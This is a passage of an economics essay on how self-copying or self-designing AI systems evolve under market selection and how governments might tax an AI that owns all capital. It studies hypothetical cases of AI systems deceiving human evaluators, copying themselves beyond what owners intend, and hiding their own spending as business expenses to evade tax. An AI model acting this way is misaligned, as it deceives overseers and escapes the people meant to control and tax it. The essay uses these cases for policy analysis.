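A broader dispute is whether AI systems will evolve in this way at all. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition between companies and between countries will favour selfish AI systems. Ely and Szentes distinguish their model from this argument because their machines help people with production and do not compete with them directly.

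In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that selection produces selfishness only when nobody directs it. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by deciding which ones reproduce. Developers likewise decide which AI systems to build and release, and can reject those that show signs of selfishness or deceit. Competition need not stop them from doing this. Airlines, for example, compete partly on safety, and flying has become much safer.

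Boudry and Friederich's test for domestication is whether humans control reproduction. Ely and Szentes's machines only partly pass it. Firms control the electricity and choose which machines to buy, but the software determines how many copies a machine makes and what they run. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems that "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources, could be a grave danger. Boudry returned to the question in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), a response to an article by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels.

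Boudry and Friederich expect AI systems to change through large, designed leaps more than through small copying errors. If so, a noisy signal would work much better than Ely and Szentes's theorem suggests. With signal errors of up to 0.1, the harshest penalty eliminates any mutant that makes over 2% more copies than it should. But designers also make small adjustments, and one that slightly increased copying could pass unnoticed.

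Ely and Szentes argue that opacity makes the danger hard to contain. Boudry and Friederich answer that farmers bred crops and animals for centuries without knowing how inheritance works. But a breeder can test each animal and keep the best ones. The model leaves out such tests, though in its bad equilibrium, where electricity is free, an owner could give a machine more of it and see whether the machine produced any of the consumption good. An owner who found a productive machine could keep its copies instead of selling them, and so would not need a market that recognised the copies' quality.

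*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) gives some experimental evidence that markets can shape AI systems. Its language-model agents answer arithmetic problems, and the more successful ones have more influence on the next generation. One market rewarded accuracy and another rewarded using few tokens, the units of text that a model processes. In a third condition, agents varied and inherited traits but selection favored none, to separate the effect of selection from random drift or bias in the changes. Each market produced agents with more of the trait it rewarded.

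This is consistent with both sides of the dispute. A market that rewards useful output will tend to produce it, but if it pays the same price for every copy, it also rewards copying.

### AI systems that design their successors

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, replaces copying errors with deliberate design. Each program proposes successors that may look nothing like it, and humans decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants. Let y_m(t) be the amount of program m in generation t, f_m the computing power that humans allot to it (its "fitness"), and Q_nm the probability that it designs program n. Then

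y_n(t + 1) = Σ_m Q_nm f_m y_m(t).

A program's eventual success depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent, the average factor by which its descendants multiply per generation over the long run. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and descendants with a fitness of 1.5. Starting with one of each, A's line has 2 members after one generation and stays at that size. B's line has 1, then 1.5, then 2.25, so it overtakes A's in the third generation and keeps growing. Selecting the program with the highest current fitness can therefore favor a line that ends up smaller.

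Evolution need not improve anything in this model, since each program could design a slightly worse successor. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and at least some fixed fraction of every program's successors are "locked" copies, which only make exact copies of themselves.

However, locked copies preserve whatever has high fitness, which may not be what people want. In Ely and Szentes's economy, the efficient machines already copy themselves perfectly but still lose to machines that make more copies.

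In Harris's model, humans can choose what to reward, but they may misjudge it. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of its real usefulness and its success at deceiving its human evaluators. If some programs can nearly maximise both at once, evolution under Harris's conditions maximises both. If there is a trade-off, deception can displace usefulness. For example, a program that scores 8 for usefulness and 4 for deception gets more computing power than an honest one that scores 10 for usefulness.

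Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgment. This would remove the advantage of deceiving human evaluators, though programs could still evolve to exploit flaws in the tests. The model is very simplified. Its programs cannot communicate, combine their code or adapt their designs to human behavior. The model also has no prices or owners, so it cannot show what people would be able to buy.

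Deception would also weaken the scrapping rule. The errors in Ely and Szentes's readings are random, so a machine cannot affect its own score. If a machine that made 1.1 copies could get the same readings as one that made a single copy, almost all its copies would score below the limit of 1.095 and be kept, and its kind would again grow by nearly 10% a generation.

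## Taxing an AI that owns all the capital

In the economy of self-copying machines, people already owned every firm, so giving them more shares could not have helped. If people consume less because an AI owns the shares, a government could transfer some of the shares or profit to them. The second welfare theorem describes what such transfers can achieve in a competitive economy.

### The second welfare theorem

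Under the second welfare theorem, an efficient allocation has prices and incomes at which firms and consumers would choose it. Debreu gave general versions of both welfare theorems in *Valuation equilibrium and Pareto optimum* (1954).

The incomes that support an allocation are usually not the ones consumers already have. *Second Welfare Theorem* (2018), a set of graduate lecture notes, therefore gives each consumer an assigned income w_i in place of the income from endowments and shares. The only restriction is that

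Σ_i w_i = p·Σ_i ω_i + Σ_j p·y_j.

The assigned incomes must add up to the value of all endowments plus all profits. The profit shares θ do not appear, because the transfers override them.

*The Second Welfare Theorem* (Border 2001) proves the theorem under conditions that are mostly about convexity. If a firm can carry out two production plans, it must also be able to carry out any mixture of them. Preferences must be continuous and locally nonsatiated. As in Arrow and Debreu's model, mixing a better bundle into a worse one must also improve it.

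The proof compares two sets. One contains every total amount of goods that could be divided to make all consumers better off than in the chosen allocation. The other contains every total that the economy can provide. The sets cannot overlap, because the chosen allocation is efficient. Since both sets are also convex, a flat surface (a line, if there are two goods) separates them, and its slope gives the prices. At these prices, no firm can earn more, and no consumer can find an equally good bundle that costs less.

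The cheapest bundle that keeps a consumer equally well off is not always the best one they can afford. Border closes this remaining gap by requiring that each consumer could have chosen something cheaper. In the small economy, suppose the AI has all 100 units of energy and people have nothing. If the AI counts, this is efficient, since making any food for people would take some energy from the AI. But the first bit of energy is so productive that the firm would start making food at any positive price. Food would have to be free, and people would then want unlimited amounts of it, so no prices and transfers support this allocation.

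Convexity fails when production has large fixed costs, as software development does. Suppose a firm needs 20 units of energy to develop a program and can then turn each further unit into one unit of food. With 100 units of energy it could make 80 units of food, but no price would lead a price-taking firm to choose that amount. If food costs no more than energy, a firm that produces loses at least the value of 20 units of energy. If food costs more, the firm can always increase its profit by expanding.

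### A tax on pure profit

Suppose the AI that wants energy owns the whole firm in the small economy, and the government wants people to have 90 units of food instead of 70.7. Making 90 units takes 81 units of energy, which leaves 19 for the AI. The firm's profit equals its energy use, 81, and the AI must keep 19 of it. A 76.5% tax on the profit, with the revenue going to people, achieves this.

A tax at rate t works like a cut in the AI's share θ from 1 to 1 − t. People get 100/√(2 − t) units of food, and a tax of 100% restores the 100 units they had when they owned the firm.

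The tax does not change the firm's choices because the plan with the highest profit also gives the owner the most after tax. A tax of exactly 100% is an exception, since the AI gets nothing from any plan and has no reason to prefer the most profitable one. A 99% tax preserves the incentive and gives people 99.5 units of food. Transferring the shares to people also avoids the problem, because the new owners want the profit.

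These results depend on the profit being a rent, which *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) defines as a return above what is necessary to induce an activity. The firm's profit was a rent because it came from a scarce plant that nobody could reproduce. Taxing the earnings of something that people have to build is different because the tax can discourage them from building it.

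When anyone could build a plant with 25 units of energy, competing firms built two and people ate 100 units of food. If the government takes two thirds of what plants earn, a plant must earn 75 before tax to recover the 25 units of energy used to build it, and it earns that much only if it is the only plant. People then eat 86.6 units of food, even though they receive all the tax revenue.

The 25 that a plant has to earn is its normal return, the minimum that investors require to invest. In practice, this return is hard to separate from rent. An AI developer's high profit may come from a monopoly or be the reward for a risky investment that happened to succeed.

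### The usual advice on taxing capital

Economists often advise governments not to tax the normal return. Suppose savings earn 5% a year and a tax takes two fifths of that, leaving 3%. A unit saved for thirty years grows to 2.4 units instead of 4.3, so the tax raises the price of consumption in thirty years by 78% relative to consumption today. A constant tax on consumption raises both prices in the same proportion, so it does not discourage saving.

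Korinek and Lockwood prove a version of this result for an economy in which people own the capital. Replacing any tax on capital income with a higher consumption tax, and adjusting the tax on wages, can leave somebody better off and nobody worse off. The proof assumes that people can borrow freely and that their relative earning abilities do not change. A sudden rise in the consumption tax also takes some of the value of existing wealth. Some experts disagree with abandoning capital income taxes, and Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez recommended taxing capital income in 2011.

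If AI replaced human labour but people still owned the capital, a consumption tax could pay for almost everything in this model. Rich owners would pay it when they spent their wealth, and the government could divide the revenue equally. Real consumption taxes have limits, such as evasion, and Korinek and Lockwood allow some taxation of capital when those limits bind.

The second welfare theorem requires transfers that do not depend on a person's behaviour. These are not practical on the necessary scale, so governments have to use taxes that distort what people buy and how much they work. *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (Diamond and Mirrlees, 1971) showed that even with such taxes, the best tax system generally leaves production efficient, so it should not tax goods that firms sell to one another.

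Their reasoning is that if the economy were producing less than it could, the government could slightly increase a payment to everyone. People's demands would change only a little, so the economy could still meet them, and people would be better off. The original position was therefore not the best one.

This argument holds only if consumers' incomes don't depend on the prices that firms face. Diamond and Mirrlees ensure this by assuming either that returns to scale are constant, so there are no profits, or that profits go to the government. They call the absence of profits "a critical assumption" and say the conclusion may fail when there are pure profits.

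Suppose an AI owns the firm and wants food, so the AI and people each get 50 of the 100 units of food. The government cannot tax the AI, but it has a public kitchen that turns each unit of energy into 0.4 units of food. That is less than the 0.5 units of food the firm makes from its last unit of energy, so the kitchen is a poor use of energy. The government still sends 36 units of people's energy there.

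| Units of food | Firm uses all the energy | 36 units go to the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 94.4 |
| People | 50 | 54.4 |
| AI | 50 | 40 |

People gain from using the kitchen because this makes energy scarcer for the firm, which then has to pay more for it. If the government could tax away the firm's profit, people would get all the food and would lose by using the kitchen. The tax would therefore remove a reason to waste resources.

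Diamond and Mirrlees also consider foreign tourists, whom they treat as consumers "whose income does not affect social welfare". Their result still holds when tourists are included. An AI that only bought things from people would be in the same position as a tourist, but one that also received untaxed profits would not.

### The best tax on an AI that owns everything

Korinek and Lockwood then suppose that one AI entity owns all the capital and people have no income except what the government gives them. This might happen if AI systems accumulate resources for their own goals. It could also describe an AI industry that belongs to a few people who already have nearly everything they want. The government gives the owner's welfare no weight and cannot tax what the owner spends on its own goals.

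There is only one good. K_t units of capital produce AK_t units of output, including the old capital that has not worn out. The AI spends d_tK_t on its own goals. The government takes a fraction τ of the rest for people to consume, and what remains is the next period's capital:

c_t = τ(A − d_t)K_t

K_{t+1} = (1 − τ)(A − d_t)K_t.

People's welfare is Σ_t βᵗ ln c_t, where β is the human discount factor. If β is 0.96, the next period's utility counts 96% as much as this period's. The AI ranks its own spending the same way, with discount factor γ.

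With this kind of ranking, the AI's best plan is to spend a fixed fraction s of output. Its capital then grows by a factor of (1 − τ)(1 − s)A each period. Leaving out terms that do not depend on s, the AI's objective is

ln s/(1 − γ) + γ ln(1 − s)/(1 − γ)².

The first term reflects the benefit of spending more of each period's output, and the second reflects the cost of slower growth. At the best s, the derivative is zero:

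1/s = γ/[(1 − γ)(1 − s)], which gives s = 1 − γ.

The AI therefore reinvests the same fraction γ of output at every tax rate. The tax lowers the return on reinvestment, but it also makes the AI poorer in the future, and with logarithmic utility these two effects on saving cancel.

From the government's point of view, each unit of capital yields γA units that it can either hand out or leave to grow. People's consumption is

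c_t = τγAK_0[(1 − τ)γA]ᵗ.

Putting this into people's welfare gives, apart from terms that do not depend on τ,

ln τ/(1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ)/(1 − β)².

This is the AI's problem again, with τ in place of s and β in place of γ. The best tax rate is therefore

τ\* = 1 − β.

The optimal tax rate depends on how patient people are, but not on how productive the capital is or how patient the AI is. Korinek and Lockwood compare the capital to a growing tree and the tax to a harvest.

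With β = 0.96 and γA = 1.2, the best tax rate is 4%. People's first-period consumption is 4.8% of the capital, and both capital and consumption grow by 15.2% a period. The table compares this with other rates, starting from 100 units of capital.

| Tax rate | Growth per period | People's consumption at first | After 10 periods | After 20 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 18.8% | 1.2 | 6.7 | 37.6 |
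| 4% | 15.2% | 4.8 | 19.8 | 81.3 |
| 10.6% | 7.3% | 12.7 | 25.7 | 52.1 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | −40% | 60 | 0.4 | 0.002 |

The government applies the 4% tax to the whole capital stock, so the tax takes a much larger share of the stock's growth. After the AI's own spending, 100 units of capital grow to 120, and the tax takes 4.8 units, or 24% of the 20 units of growth.

The 10.6% rate is best for people who are less willing to accept low consumption now in return for more later. Economists measure this willingness by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, σ. It equals 1 for logarithmic utility, and the general formula is

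τ\* = 1 − β^σ(γA)^(σ−1).

If σ is 0.5, which Korinek and Lockwood consider more realistic, the best tax rate is about 11%. People know they will be much richer later, so they want to consume more now. Productivity also matters in this case, since faster growth justifies a higher tax.

The choice of β is partly a choice between generations. A government with a β of 0.99 and logarithmic utility would tax at 1%, and for the first 45 periods people would consume less than under the 4% tax. As β approaches 1, the tax rate approaches zero and the higher consumption comes later and later.

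With no tax, people consume nothing, however fast the economy grows. As in the small economy, this outcome is Pareto efficient if the AI counts, but it is about as inefficient as an economy can be if only people count.

### Why the advice reverses

A consumption tax can reach the normal return on capital when people own the capital, because they eventually spend that return on consumption. An AI that owns all the capital spends the return on more capital and on its own goals, so a tax on human consumption would only take back part of what the government had given people.

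The reversal depends on the government being unable to tax the AI's own spending. Korinek and Lockwood say that if the government could tax that spending, it should do so instead of taxing the capital. In the small economy, a tax that doubled the price of energy for the AI alone would leave people with 81.6 units of food, the same as a 50% profit tax. But a tax inspector would have to distinguish the electricity an AI uses for its own goals from the electricity it uses in production.

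Existing corporate taxes would not be enough either. They let companies deduct depreciation and interest, which roughly exempts the normal return. As Korinek and Lockwood explain in *The future of tax policy* (2026), an AI that ran a company and reinvested most of the surplus might report little taxable profit. An effective tax would have to cover everything the AI accumulated.

The same reasoning applies to proposals to tax robots or computing power. As long as people own the capital, Korinek and Lockwood advise against these taxes except as a second-best way to raise revenue, because the taxes discourage useful investment. They prefer taxes on the AI services that consumers buy. If AI systems owned the robots and computers, taxing the equipment would be one way to transfer some of their income to people.

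### Taxing the capital or owning it

The second welfare theorem suggests another remedy, a one-time transfer of some of the capital to people. To compare this with the tax, we suppose that the AI is as patient as people, so that γ is also 0.96 and A is 1.25. The economy again starts with 100 units of capital, and each owner decides how much of its own output to reinvest.

| Arrangement | People's first consumption | AI's first spending | Growth per period |
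|---|---|---|---|
| AI owns everything, no tax | 0 | 5 | 20% |
| AI owns everything, 4% tax | 4.8 | 5 | 15.2% |
| People and the AI own half each | 2.5 | 2.5 | 20% |
| People own everything | 5 | 0 | 20% |

Dividing the capital equally is better than the tax for both people and the AI. People consume less for the first 16 periods and more from then on. By their own measure of welfare, the change is worth as much as a permanent 39% increase in consumption. For the AI, it is worth as much as a 33% increase in spending.

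The tax does worse because neither the government nor the AI gets the full return on the capital it leaves invested. The government takes 4% of what the AI reinvests, and the AI spends 4% of the output from what the government leaves untaxed. If the AI's welfare counts, the taxed economy is not Pareto efficient. If it doesn't, people do best by owning everything. A nonprofit AI that shared people's goals would have the same effect as people owning everything. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that such an AI should spend nothing on itself and pay out a fraction 1 − β of its resources each period.

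They agree that an unexpected, one-time levy on capital is better than a continuing tax on its return. But a government that has seized capital once might do so again, and owners who expect that will invest less. Korinek and Lockwood therefore suggest that governments acquire shares in AI companies early, for example by buying them with tax revenue. The shares would also work as insurance, paying little if AI progress stalled and a great deal if AI transformed the economy. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the research, describes a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for "equity taxes" that would create public ownership of generative AI firms.

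If a firm pays out its profit, a 40% public stake brings in as much as a 40% profit tax. State funds that already hold shares in ordinary companies rely on such payments. But a minority stake in a company that reinvests all its profit forever might pay nothing, and if an AI owned everything else, the public could sell its shares only to the AI. In the table, people who own half the capital can decide how much of its output to consume, which ordinary minority shareholders cannot do.

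### Conditions for a superintelligent economy

The comparison assumes that a transfer has its intended effect. Perrier's paper on the second welfare theorem and superintelligence examines this assumption. In a "superintelligent economy", at least one AI is so capable at some task that institutions cannot adequately check its work or respond to it. Perrier argues that in such an economy, the standard proof can guarantee the chosen outcome only under seven conditions.

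The first condition is the theorem's usual convexity assumption, or a substitute for it. In an economy with very many small participants, their departures from convexity average out, and Perrier proves a version of this result for economies with AI. The result would not help much if a single AI owned all the capital, because that AI would not be small relative to the economy.

The list of beings whose welfare counts must also stay the same across settings. If an AI chooses by different rankings in different settings, a public rule must determine which ranking measures its welfare. Perrier calls such an AI "preference-superposed". These two conditions would be less of an obstacle to a government that cared only about people, since it would not need to secure any particular level of welfare for the AI.

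Another condition is that the law directly protects any rights that no amount of goods can replace. If people need a right to refuse manipulation, for example, a larger transfer is no substitute. Self-modification and copying also need rules if they affect the outcome. A tax that exempted each owner's first unit of profit would collect nothing from an AI that divided a profit of 100 among 100 copies of itself.

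The timing of manipulation also matters. Perrier divides the process into three steps: the government announces prices and transfers, it makes the transfers, and then people trade. If an AI changes what people want between the second and third steps, they may no longer choose the bundles the government planned for. Ordinary learning doesn't disrupt the plan as long as people still prefer those bundles to anything else they can afford.

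The last condition is that the government can detect any departure from the plan that affects welfare. Suppose the government taxes the small economy's firm at 100%, and the AI records the energy it uses for itself as a business expense. The firm buys all 100 units of energy, uses 50 to make food and passes 50 to the AI. It reports revenue of 100 and costs of 100, so it owes no tax. People get 70.7 units of food, the same as they would without a tax.

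Perrier shows that the standard proof needs these conditions, but other ways of supporting an efficient outcome may exist. The theorem also does not measure how much people lose when a condition is only slightly violated. A government that detected most of the hidden energy would still collect most of the tax.

### Who would enforce the tax?

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, distinguishes two versions of an AI-dominated economy. In the one where humans are still in charge, Weinzierl is less worried than Korinek and Lockwood about taxing capital. Most countries already tax capital, whatever the theory recommends, and in a very rich economy some lost investment would be a minor concern. Such taxes may also make people more willing to see the economic system as legitimate, a benefit that the standard models leave out.

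Weinzierl asks why the AI would "allow" the tax if humans are not in charge. Korinek and Lockwood's model cannot be used to answer this question because it assumes the government can collect the tax. The AI in the model adjusts its spending but never hides capital, moves it abroad or lobbies for a lower rate.

An AI that owned all the capital would have a strong incentive to avoid being taxed. With a discount factor of 0.96, it would be willing to give up 62% of its capital to escape a permanent 4% tax. A more patient AI, with a discount factor of 0.99, would give up 98%. Patient AI systems, which are the most likely to accumulate capital, would therefore also gain the most from avoiding the tax.

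A government that could collect the tax might still not pass the revenue on to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues' concern about states that no longer need their citizens applies here. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, all the revenue reaches people. If officials kept half of it, people's first-period consumption would be 2.4% of the capital instead of 4.8%.

Public shareholding faces the same difficulty. If the public acquired shares while people still controlled the courts and the police, it would have a legal claim before AI systems owned most of the economy, but somebody would still have to make the AI-owned companies honour it.
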